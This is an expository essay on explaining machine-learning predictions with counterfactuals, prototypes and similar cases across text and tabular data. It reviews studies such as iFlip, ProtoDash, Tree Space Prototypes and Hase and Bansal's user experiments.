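Wu and colleagues tested how well 13 graduate students, who had experience with model explanations, could predict the output of a classifier that labels two questions as duplicates or not. For each case, the students saw the classifier's prediction and an importance score for each word, then wrote about six variants and saw the predictions for those. They then predicted the output for new variants. On variants that Polyjuice had generated and a program had selected for contradicting the importance scores, the students were wrong 45% of the time, almost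 as often as if they had guessed. In one case, replacing "friend" with "woman" in a question about depression changed the prediction, although "friend" had a low importance score.

So even experts who had explored a prediction themselves had missed a lot. But the students didn't predict again after seeing the surprising variants, so the experiment doesn't show that the variants taught them anything.

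### Counterfactuals written by large language models

A developer can now ask a large language model to rewrite a text so that a classifier changes its prediction. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested this with three language models for the rewriting and BERT, a much smaller network, as the classifier. It compared a single request with a loop that runs BERT on the new text and, if BERT doesn't predict the target label, gives the language model feedback for another attempt. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced BERT's prediction, or the language model's own criticism of its attempt.

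The table shows the results for the largest writer, Llama 3.3 70B, using its own criticism as feedback. Similarity compares the embeddings of the original and the counterfactual, and is 1 if they are identical. Perplexity measures how unlikely the wording is according to GPT-2, so lower numbers mean more fluent text. In the third task, BERT predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the writer may edit only the first sentence.

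| Task | Method | Validity | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | One request | 92.4% | 0.87 | 34.9 |
| Film reviews | Loop | 99.6% | 0.90 | 36.9 |
| News, four topics | One request | 41.6% | 0.71 | 56.6 |
| News, four topics | Loop | 90.0% | 0.53 | 63.9 |
| Relation between two sentences | One request | 40.2% | 0.90 | 41.5 |
| Relation between two sentences | Loop | 56.6% | 0.82 | 69.5 |

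A single request nearly always works for film reviews, probably because what makes a review negative is largely the same for Llama and BERT. It fails for most news articles, where the model writing the counterfactual has to predict which words BERT associates with business or science. When Qwen3-32B wrote the news counterfactuals, only 16.4% were valid. The loop more than doubled Llama's success rate on news, but the articles it produced were much less like the originals.

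A writer can misjudge the classifier and still produce a valid counterfactual, which hides the mistake that an invalid one would reveal. Suppose somebody asks a language model to make the 7/10 review negative. It would probably turn "outstanding" into "poor" and "fun" into "dull", and lower the score to match. The new text would be fluent and convincing, and the classifier would call it negative. A reader would conclude that the classifier had responded to the criticism of the acting, when that criticism reflected the writer's idea of a bad review and changing the score alone would have been enough.

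Checking validity can't expose this, just as it couldn't expose an unnecessary ruler in an image of a skin lesion. A developer can instead undo the changes one at a time and run the classifier again after each. In this example, the prediction would stay negative if the developer restored the praise and left only the score changed. MiCE reduces the risk by using the predictor to choose which words to edit. Feedback about important words can also reduce it in the loop, but in both cases the new words still come from the writer.

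Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate counterfactuals for ten news articles. The raters preferred the loop's counterfactuals to those from two other methods, but only three people took part, and none had to predict what BERT would do.

### Asking a language model about its own predictions

A language model that makes a prediction can also write the counterfactual itself, so a second model can't distort the explanation. A user might ask a chatbot, "How would this review have to change for you to call it negative?" To answer well, the model must predict its own response to a different text. Researchers can check the answer by giving the rewritten review to the same model in a new conversation.

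*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (learned weights) could write counterfactuals for their own predictions on six datasets. For single sentences from film reviews, six of the models wrote valid counterfactuals 84% to 99% of the time, and the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 42% of the time. The average valid counterfactual changed 42% to 80% of the text, depending on the model, so many were close to being new sentences.

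On school mathematics problems, no model scored above 13% when simply asked for a counterfactual. When the models first had to name the parts of the problem behind their answer and then change only those, one Mistral model scored above 70%, but no other model exceeded 10%. In one problem, a box weighed 2 pounds at first, and its weight then tripled, rose by another 2 pounds and doubled. A Llama model correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds, when 3.5 would have worked. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, but the model answered 26.

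The test has to be run in a new conversation. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the earlier exchange in place, validity on the mathematics problems with the simple request rose from 0% to 86% for the same Mistral model and from 6% to 85% for a Gemma model. The problems were the same, but the target answer was now in the text the model was working from. So a user who checks a chatbot's counterfactual in the same conversation may get a confirmation that means very little. On some other tasks, the earlier exchange lowered validity.

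### Changing the answer or changing little

A valid counterfactual can still be useless if it changes far more than necessary. Nobody can list every possible text to find the smallest edit that works, so *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) used small tables and put each row into words. A row might give a house's area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model judged whether the price was above $1.5 million. The other tables covered income and heart disease. Each table contained every combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 rows. Asking a model about every row revealed exactly where its decision boundary was and which valid change was the smallest.

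They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. They asked each model for a counterfactual and then, separately, for one with the smallest possible change. The overshoot in the table is calculated only for valid counterfactuals. It is the distance beyond the smallest valid change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Any counterfactual | Smallest change requested |
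|---|---|---|
| Validity for income, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Overshoot of o3 for house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Smallest valid change found exactly, average of all models and tables | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the table, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

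Validity and small changes conflict. Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet and the model would call it expensive from 4,000, if nothing else changed. The answer "10,000 square feet" is valid, but it would also be valid if the threshold were 3,500 or 9,000, so the user learns almost nothing about where the threshold is. The answer "3,500 square feet" would be more informative if it were valid, but the model still wouldn't call a house of that size expensive. To give an answer that is both valid and informative, the model must be able to locate its own threshold.

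Mayne and colleagues examined three possible causes. The most likely is that the models don't work out how they themselves would respond. In 30 written chains of reasoning from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found correct distance calculations but no attempt to predict its own answer. It wrote as if somebody else's model would judge the house. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions and an inability to measure distance are less likely causes. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording, and o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

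Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation, and Mayne and colleagues think new training objectives are probably necessary. *Macro* (2026) moves toward such an objective by training language models on comparisons between better and worse counterfactuals in several languages.

### A test on real reviews

Descriptions of houses are tabular data written as sentences, and counterfactuals may be easier to produce for real text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used full film reviews and a task about the relation between two sentences. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models for minimal edits that would reverse the models' own predictions. They also measured how many of the changes fell within passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer. In one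 version of the prompt, the model had to list the words responsible for its prediction, then change only those.

| Model and request, film reviews | Validity | Text changed | Changes within human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain request | 82.4% | 11.7% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, words listed first | 89.4% | 8.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, plain request | 94.0% | 22.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, words listed first | 82.9% | 11.3% | 59.8% |

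The conflict looks milder here than in the house table, since the large models changed a modest share of the review and still usually reversed their prediction. This is perhaps partly because a review has no hidden threshold to guess, and replacing enough words of praise nearly always works. But the researchers couldn't compare these edits with the smallest valid ones, and an edit of 11.7% is still far too large if changing a single score would have been enough.

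The results for Qwen also show that a request can make an explanation look better than it is. With the words listed first, Qwen's edits were smaller and agreed more with human judgement, but they were valid less often. Someone who only read the edits would probably have preferred these.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size, while Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with a model's general ability. The two results are compatible, because the smallest models Kalyvas and colleagues tested had only 1 to 3 billion parameters and often couldn't do the task at all. With a plain request, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters reversed its prediction for just 3% of the reviews. Among the largest models the gain was small, from 92% for the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 94% for the one with 72 billion. All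 ten models date from 2024, and none of the models in this study or the two earlier ones is among the leading models of 2026.

### Classifying a text by its resemblance to stored sentences

ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with stored patches, and a text classifier can do the same with sentences. *Learning to Explain* (2025) describes such a classifier as a simpler substitute for a large language model. The classifier embeds every training sentence and clusters the embeddings. The centre of each cluster becomes a prototype, and the classifier displays the training sentence closest to that centre. To classify a new text, it compares each sentence with every prototype, uses the similarities to make a prediction for that sentence, and adds up the predictions.

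In an invented example with two prototypes, "A beautifully shot film" counts towards a positive verdict with a weight of 1, and "I wanted my money back" has a weight of −1.

| Sentence in the new review | Similarity to "A beautifully shot film" | Similarity to "I wanted my money back" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photography is gorgeous. | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| The story drags. | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
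| I won't watch it again. | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

The contributions add up to −0.4, so the model classifies the review as negative. A reader can follow the sum and see which sentence contributed most.

The displayed sentence may not represent its prototype well. Unlike a patch in ProtoPNet, it is only the nearest neighbour of the prototype that the classifier uses, and further training can move the prototype again. As with images, the reader also can't see why two embeddings are similar. For sentences, the reason could be topic, tone or length.

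*Prototype Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that write text. In its model, PRISM, a prototype stands for a recurring situation in a text and the words likely to come next. One prototype responds to passages about social and educational goals, such as "which cultivates in each student a sense of", and makes the words "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" more likely. The fragments are easy to read, but the reader has to work out what they have in common. An automatic label, "psychological concepts", helps somewhat but is vaguer than the examples.

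### Sentences, reviews and long documents

Molnar's judgement that people can usually interpret texts fits single sentences best. A reader can take in "The acting is superb" and its counterfactual at a glance. But a sentence has so few words that a counterfactual may replace most of them, as happened with the film-review sentences in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study. They found that smaller relative changes could be enough for longer inputs.

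But a smaller percentage of a longer text can still be a lot to read. MiCE changed an average of 17.3% of the words in film reviews, which is about 40 words in a 230-word review. Only 18% of its edits changed 5% of the words or fewer, which is about 11 words in the same review. At the average rate, a counterfactual for a 5,000-word contract would change 865 words. Highlighting would help a reader find them, but 865 changes are no easier to use than a table with hundreds of columns. The changed words also often make sense only in context, so the reader may have to read much of the contract too.

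Whole-document prototypes would have the same problem, which is a good reason to store sentences instead. The reader then compares two sentences, however long the document is. Some methods use even smaller units. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) divides sentences into parts, so that "lovely room, dreadful breakfast" can match two different prototypes.

Smaller units of text lose more context. "I expected a masterpiece" sounds like praise unless the next sentence is "I was wrong", and a classifier that adds up separate sentences can't use their order. ProtoryNet, which *MD-ProTector* (2026) describes briefly, can use it because it classifies a document by the sequence of prototypes matched to its sentences. The reader then has to follow the sequence too, comparing ten pairs of sentence and prototype for a ten-sentence review and 300 for a 300-sentence report. A program that displays only the report's five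 most important pairs leaves out the context that made the sequence useful.

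## Prototypes and similar cases in tables

Suppose a bank wants to show an applicant what its refused applications typically look like. It picks a prototype, a real row with 200 columns. The applicant has to interpret each value separately and guess which columns the model used. If the model relies on five of them, the other 195 only distract her.

Molnar's reservation also appears in the survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), which counts an example as a suitably brief explanation only if people can understand the example itself.

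The bank could instead show her a similar case, a real customer from the training data whose row is close to hers, so that she can compare the two. But in a table with many columns, even the most similar customer may differ from her considerably.

### When no row is much closer than the rest

Suppose a table has $d$ independent features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For two random rows, the squared difference in one feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √8. Over all features, the squared distance has an average of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$, so relative to its average it varies by

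$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

With 5 features this is 63%, and with 500 it is only 6.3%.

If a bank compares a typical applicant with 10,000 other customers on 5 features, the nearest customer is about one seventh as far from her as the average customer. With 500 features, the nearest is about nine tenths as far away as the average, so the bank's "most similar customer" would be hardly more like her than one picked at random. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in 1999 that if the relative variation in distances shrinks towards 0 as features are added, the nearest point ends up almost as far away as the farthest.

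Correlated features weaken the effect. If the 500 columns were 100 copies of the same five features, the relative variation would still be 63%. Real tables lie between this case and independent columns, since customers with high incomes, for example, also tend to have high rents and credit limits. A developer therefore can't judge from the number of columns alone whether similar cases are really similar. They can find out by comparing the nearest distance with the average one. The reader still has just as many columns to read when features are correlated.

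### What people thought of similar cases

Few researchers have tested similar cases as explanations on people. *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explaining by example, fewer than five of which included adequate user tests. The two most detailed studies used table rows that anyone could understand.

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) uses invented decisions about loans, insurance and other matters. In one, an insurer refuses Sarah its cheapest premium. The description lists six facts about her, such as her age, her monthly mileage and how often she speeds. One explanation describes Claire, a customer with nearly the same values who had an accident the following year. Others list how far each value would have to change to reverse the decision, how strongly each feature counted,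 or how people in the same demographic groups had fared.

When 65 people compared all four styles for the same loan and insurance decisions, they gave similar cases lower ratings for fairness and for using appropriate factors. The difference was most consistent against the lists of changes. In a separate experiment, 325 people each saw at most one style, and the style made little difference. A refused applicant usually gets one explanation, so the second experiment is closer to her situation unless she applies to several lenders. In interviews, a participant objected that one employee's poor performance didn't mean the next would also perform badly.

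The explanations in that study didn't come from a real model. For *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that produced the same four styles of explanation for a real model, which predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature value and converts the total into a probability. It used five features: race, age group, seriousness of the charge, number of previous convictions, and whether the person had juvenile convictions. These features allow only 200 combinations, and the training data had 4,222 rows, an average of about 21 per combination. The program could often find people identical to the defendant on all five features, so it reported what share of them had the outcome the model predicted. In one explanation, participants read that six of ten people identical to a defendant named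 Iliana had reoffended.

Each of the 160 participants rated the fairness of six predictions. They rated predictions explained with similar cases as slightly less fair than those explained with the two styles that describe the model or the data as a whole, but the difference was only marginally significant. One participant found it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

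Similar cases may also have helped participants notice a problem. Participants rated predictions as less fair when a different race would have changed the result. This gap in ratings was somewhat larger with similar cases than with the list of feature weights, though the difference was again only marginally significant. The predictions that depended on race were all close to the decision boundary, and a nearly even split among identical people is a sign of this.

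The similar cases sometimes contradicted the prediction they were supposed to explain. Dodge reports that for 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome. Suppose four of ten people identical to a defendant reoffended. The model may still give the defendant a 55% risk, because it uses weights learned from all 4,222 rows rather than counting those ten people. That estimate may be right, since even with a true risk of 55%, fewer than half will reoffend in about 26% of groups of ten. Some of the contradictions may therefore reflect small groups rather than bad predictions.

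Van der Waa and colleagues' 2021 study of diabetes advice had more worrying results, because they concern what people did as well as what they thought. According to the summary Dodge quotes, neither rules nor examples improved people's performance on the task, but both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system.

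### Dodge's case against similar cases

Dodge concludes that developers shouldn't explain a prediction with similar cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbours classifier or something close to it. The most similar data points determine such a classifier's prediction, as in Molnar's example with images. For most other models, Dodge calls the explanation unsound, meaning it doesn't accurately describe how the model works. Logistic regression doesn't make predictions by comparing a defendant with similar ones, so the explanation can contradict the prediction.

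This criticism is right, but it applies regardless of the number of columns. Every participant could read the five features in the reoffending table, and the explanations were still unsound. The same problem arises with images, since an ordinary network doesn't retrieve other beagle images when it classifies a beagle. Neither Binns and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues compared narrow tables with wide ones, so their results don't test Molnar's claim, but they do show that people can read a row easily and still find it a poor explanation.

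The first of Dodge's four broader arguments is that people seem to dislike similar cases. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the dislike was clear only when people compared several styles of explanation. In the experiment with the photographs of meals, people also preferred the explanation that helped them less.

Dodge also argues that distances between rows mean little, mostly because tables are missing relevant columns rather than because they are wide. An insurer may know Sarah's mileage but not how much she drinks or how willing she is to take risks. Suppose Claire is 1 unit away from Sarah and Dora is 2 units away. If Sarah and Claire differ by 3 units on a missing feature, and Sarah and Dora don't differ on it at all, including that feature makes Claire's distance √10, or about 3.2, and Dora becomes the closer match. Adding columns would help, but it would also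 make the rows longer.

The missing features matter if the insurer uses Claire's accident as a reason to expect one from Sarah. They matter much less for explaining the model, which can't use features outside the table either. But Dodge also points out that moving the same distance can cross the decision boundary in one part of the table and not in another, which does affect explanations of the model.

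The third argument is that a few examples are too weak as evidence to prove that a prediction is right. Dodge compares relying on them to the fallacy of proof by example. That is a good reason not to present Claire as a justification, but it doesn't rule out every use. If a judge sees that six of ten identical defendants reoffended, the judge learns that the case is a close call, which the prediction "will reoffend" alone doesn't show.

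Finally, the developer needs access to the training data and permission to show it. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination such as gender, race, date of birth and location can identify a person. Each additional column makes a customer easier to recognise. A bank that shows 200 columns of another customer's data may breach its duty of confidentiality, and the explanation would also be too long for anyone to read.

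### Marking the features that matter

Marking the important features can make a long row easier to read. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a method that sorts rows into clusters, picks a real row as the prototype of each cluster, and marks the features that define the cluster. In a table of recipes with a column for each ingredient, one prototype was a generic chili recipe, and the method marked beer, chili powder and tomato.

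The method assumes that each value in a row comes from one of the clusters. Within a cluster, a marked feature usually has the same value as the prototype, while an unmarked feature can have any value. For each possible value $v$ of a feature, the method calculates

$$g(v)=\lambda\,(1+c\cdot m(v))$$

where $m(v)$ is 1 if the feature is marked and $v$ is the prototype's value, and 0 otherwise. Dividing $g(v)$ by the sum over all values gives the expected probability of $v$. Suppose a column for job type has the values "permanent", "temporary" and "none", and the prototype has a permanent job. If λ is 1 and $c$ is 50, as in the paper's experiments, marking the feature gives "permanent" an expected probability of 51/53, or 96%. If the feature is unmarked, each value has an expected probability of one third.

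The program begins with random assignments. It then repeatedly redraws the cluster for each value, the prototypes and the marks, favouring choices that fit the data and the other current choices. A feature is likely to be marked if most of its values assigned to the cluster match the prototype's. In images of handwritten digits, the method also marked blank pixels. These can help tell digits apart, since a 7, for example, is blank on the left where a 9 has its loop.

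The user has to choose the number of clusters and a setting that controls how many features the method tends to mark. The basic version also works only with categories. For a column such as income, the user must group the values into bands or decide how close two incomes have to be to count as equal.

Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each participant saw the ingredients of 16 recipes, one recipe at a time, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. In half of the questions, participants saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. In the other half, they saw an equally long list of each cluster's top ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes a cluster by how probable each ingredient is.

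Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with the LDA lists, a statistically significant difference based on 192 answers for each method. They took about as long with either method and had no preference. A real recipe probably helps because its ingredients belong together, whereas a list of common ingredients can mix several dishes.

But participants saw the prototypes without the marks, so the experiment didn't test whether marking features helps. Recipes are also unusually easy rows to read, because everybody knows ingredients like tomato and the reader sees only the ingredients that are present. The experiment shows that people can learn from a typical row when its columns are familiar and most of them can be left out.

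Like MMD-critic, the method describes the data, not the bank's model. When most refused applicants in a cluster have temporary jobs, the method may mark job type even if the bank's model ignores it. Running the method only on refused applications wouldn't solve this, because the marks would still show what those applicants have in common rather than why the model refused them.

### ProtoDash and its weights

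Gurumoorthy and colleagues developed ProtoDash from MMD-critic and added a weight for each prototype. ProtoDash looks for the prototypes $z_j$ and weights $w_j$ that maximise

$$l(w)=\sum_j w_j\mu_j-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j\,k(z_i,z_j),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity between prototype $z_j$ and the data, and $k$ is the kernel. Maximising this is equivalent to minimising a weighted version of MMD². At each step, ProtoDash takes each remaining row's average similarity to the data and subtracts its weighted similarity to the prototypes it already has. It adds the row with the highest result and then recalculates all the weights.

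With the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6 from the MMD-critic example, ProtoDash first picks 1, with a weight of 0.434, and then 6, with a weight of 0.25. The 1 counts for more because it also represents 0 and 2. MMD-critic would pick the same two numbers but weight them equally. ProtoDash's weights can't be negative, which makes them easier to compare, since most readers wouldn't know how to interpret a typical customer with a weight of −0.3.

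ProtoDash can also pick rows from one table to represent another table, which can contain just one applicant. IBM's software library AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) demonstrates this on applications for credit secured on a home. It shows a loan officer a few earlier applicants who had the same outcome as the current one, each with a weight.

Suppose three earlier applicants have similarities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.70 to the current one. The first two are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95, while the first and third have a similarity of 0.5. ProtoDash picks the first applicant with a weight of 0.8. The second would then add almost nothing, so it scores only 0.79 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.03, while the third scores 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.30. ProtoDash therefore adds the third and changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. A search for the two nearest rows would have shown the loan officer the first two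 applicants, who are nearly identical.

The weights show how much each earlier applicant contributes to the likeness. A loan officer could easily mistake this for how much that applicant influenced the model. The weights also don't reduce the amount there is to read. The table in IBM's demonstration has 23 columns, so comparing an applicant with five others means reading 138 values. In a table with hundreds of independent columns, a kernel based on ordinary distance would also give most rows similar scores.

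Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested ProtoDash on customer records from a large retailer. They selected about 1.5 million regular customers to represent the members of its loyalty programme, and gave domain experts the 100 with the highest weights. The experts reported that 83 of these had joined the programme in 2017. The researchers knew of only 9,878 regular customers who had joined the year before, or about one in 8,000, so high weights were evidently associated with joining. This result supports using ProtoDash to find customers, but not as an explanation, because the retailer could send those 100 people an offer without understanding any of their records.

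In another test, they compared 40 health questionnaires by how well prototypes from one represented the answers to another. The questionnaire on early childhood best represented the one on income, and the researchers treated this as a sign that early childhood affects income. They cite a study on social mobility as support, but similarity between two sets of answers can't show that one affects the other.

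ProtoDash also has a theoretical guarantee that applies to a much wider range of kernels than MMD-critic's. But the guarantee weakens as rows become more alike, and can fall below 1% of the best possible score if two rows have a similarity of 0.9. In the researchers' tests, ProtoDash did almost as well as a slower greedy search.

### Measuring similarity with the model's own trees

The Bayesian Case Model and ProtoDash both compare rows regardless of which columns matter to the bank's model. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016) uses the model itself to measure similarity. Its method is for models made of many decision trees, and the paper demonstrates it on random forests. Each tree puts a row through a series of tests, such as whether the income is above 40,000, ending at a leaf. The similarity of two rows, called their proximity, is the share of trees in which they reach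 the same leaf.

If two applicants reach the same leaf in 80 of 100 trees, their proximity is 0.8. Differences in a column that no tree splits on don't affect proximity, so if the forest uses only five of 200 columns, the other 195 don't matter. Proximity works with numbers and categories, and converting all incomes from pounds to pence doesn't change it.

This largely answers Dodge's complaint about soundness, because a random forest resembles a nearest-neighbours classifier. A typical forest estimates a probability by averaging the outcomes of the training rows in the leaf that the applicant reaches in each tree, then averaging over all trees. Suppose a forest has three trees, and Ben and Carla repaid their loans while Dan did not.

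| Tree | Earlier applicants in the same leaf | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ben and Carla | 100% |
| Second | Ben and Dan | 50% |
| Third | Dan | 0% |

The forest gives the applicant a 50% chance of repaying. Ben contributes half of the average in two of the three trees, so his share of the prediction is one third. Carla's share is one sixth and Dan's is one half. These three people and their shares fully account for the prediction, which similar cases can't do for a logistic regression. (Real forests usually train each tree on a random sample of the rows, which changes the shares but not the principle.)

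Proximity doesn't quite match these shares. Ben and Dan are each in the applicant's leaf in two of three trees, so both have a proximity of 0.67, although Dan has the larger share because he is alone in one of those leaves. To give a sound explanation, a bank would have to show the shares instead. But with hundreds of trees, thousands of people may have small shares, and a short list would leave most of them out.

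The argument applies to many models in use. In a 2021 survey that Dodge cites, use of decision trees or random forests was 74.1%, while use of nearest-neighbours classifiers was at most 3.3%. The argument doesn't carry over directly to boosted trees such as XGBoost, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones instead of making its own prediction.

To find a prototype for a class, Tan and colleagues look for a row whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the same class and whose farthest neighbours mostly belong to others. If some rows of the class are too far from that prototype, they split the class into two groups and find a prototype for each. They repeat this until every row is near a prototype of its own class.

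They tested the prototypes by giving each new data point the class of its nearest prototype. The table shows the results for two of their three datasets. Set cover, an earlier method, tries to cover each class with balls centred on prototypes. The two rows for tree space prototypes differ in the threshold for how close a prototype must be.

| Method | Diabetes, 8 features: prototypes | Accuracy | Glass, 9 features: prototypes | Accuracy |
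|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | 6 | 75% | 18 | 56% |
| Set cover, ordinary distance | 461 | 76% | 27 | 67% |
| Set cover, forest proximity | 456 | 75% | 119 | 70% |
| Tree space prototypes, threshold 0 | 2 | 72% | 6 | 35% |
| Tree space prototypes, threshold 0.1 | 8 | 70% | 18 | 47% |

For diabetes, two rows did nearly as well as the entire training set of 461. A doctor could read two rows of eight values in a minute. For the types of glass, the method did badly, even compared with k-medoids using the same number of prototypes. The proximity wasn't necessarily the cause, since set cover got its best result with it, though with 119 prototypes. The glass data had only 128 training rows for six classes, so each test also involved few rows.

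None of the tables had more than nine features, so the method remains untested on tables with many features, where ignoring the irrelevant ones would help most. Tan and colleagues planned to ask experts whether the prototypes were good, but the paper reports no such test.

Forest proximity helps the program choose a better row, but it doesn't show the reader which columns to look at. A developer could show them by printing only the columns the trees use. The XGBoost model for the promoters table used one of 58 columns, so a prototype for that model could be a single value. But if a forest uses all 200 columns of a bank's table, the prototype is as hard to read as before.

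Researchers are still developing prototype models for tables. *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (2026) continues work on models that select pivotal data points and use them to make decisions. It cites ProtoNAM, by Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, which combines prototypes with a neural additive model. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each column, so a reader of a 200-column table can start with the columns that contributed most.

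## Experiments that compare the same explanations across kinds of data

People did well with prototypes of recipes and poorly with matched patches of birds, but the participants, questions and explanations also differed, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the kind of data. A fairer comparison would change the data and keep the explanations the same, as two teams nearly did in 2020.

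### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal ran both of their simulation tests on text and on a table. One neural network classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted whether each person in Adult, the census table from the FlowCF experiment, earned more than $50,000 a year.

The table had 12 columns. Hase and Bansal prepared it the same way as *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which prints one row in full. That row describes a married white man from the United States, aged 28 to 37 and listed as a husband, who graduated from high school, has a blue-collar job in the private sector, works at most 40 hours a week, and has no capital gains and low capital losses. A whole row fits in one sentence, so this is the kind of table that Molnar expected to work.

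Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME makes many altered versions of a data point, fits a simple additive model to the predictions for them, and reports the weights of five features. Anchor gives a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is almost always positive".

The prototype method is itself a classifier that gives each data point the class of its most similar prototype. Participants saw that prototype and up to six of the features that contributed most to the similarity.

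The decision-boundary method produces a counterfactual with intermediate steps. It generates 10,000 altered versions of the data point, keeps those that change the model's prediction, and picks the one with the fewest changes. It then makes those changes one at a time. Participants saw the last few steps and how the model's output changed at each. The fifth kind of explanation combined the other four.

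Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and kept the data from 29. Ten of them came back for a second test with the other dataset and a different explanation. The 39 tests covered ten combinations of explanation and dataset, with about four people per combination, and produced 2,166 answers.

Without explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 62.7% of the time for reviews and 70.7% for tabular data. The table below shows how much each explanation changed this accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The figures combine the forward and counterfactual tests. The differences in the last column are calculated from Hase and Bansal's results, assuming the groups are independent.

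| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | Difference (table minus reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +10.3 ± 13.0 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +3.3 ± 12.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.0 ± 14.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | +7.2 ± 16.6 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −3.5 ± 15.1 |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, most of them by a wide margin, so the differences between the text and table results could easily be luck. Prototypes did slightly better with text than with the table, and counterfactuals did better with the table, as one would expect if people find whole rows hard to interpret and lists of changes easy. The ranking of the explanations also changes with the data, and this too could easily be luck.

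Only LIME on tabular data had a clear effect, and that result is less certain than it looks because Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of explanation method and data type. If none of the combinations had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one result looked as convincing as LIME's.

An earlier experiment gives LIME some support. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict models' outputs for Adult, for a table about released prisoners, and for questions about two photographs, and let them answer "I don't know". On Adult, after two explanations, students with LIME answered 79% of the questions and got 90% of those right. Students with anchors answered 62% and got 87% of those right. If they had guessed the rest and got half of them right, their overall accuracy would have been about 81% with LIME and 73% with anchors.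 Hase and Bansal, who required participants to answer every question, measured 82% accuracy with LIME on Adult.

Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless concluded that anchors were better, because people who used them knew when to abstain and answered faster. In one of the two photograph tasks, students were right in 93% of the cases they answered when they had an anchor, compared with 57.5% with LIME and 61.5% with no explanation. So the choice between anchors and LIME, neither of which shows a data point, depends partly on whether a wrong prediction is worse than none.

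### When a prototype or a counterfactual helped

Hase and Bansal also grouped their results by test. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (with an interval of ±8.6) in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed in view, but lowered it by 2.6 points (±9.6) in the forward test, where it didn't. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the data point in question. The estimated effect of counterfactual explanations was close to zero in both tests (+2.5 and −0.9 points), with intervals of almost 12 points either way.

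The prototype seems to have helped in one case, where the model called the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. The altered version began "Mostly just bothers". The prototype was a review of a film that "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget". Both reviews open with a complaint and then mention something good. This suggests that the model would still call the altered version positive, and it did. With the prototype or LIME, five of six answers were right, up from three of six before.

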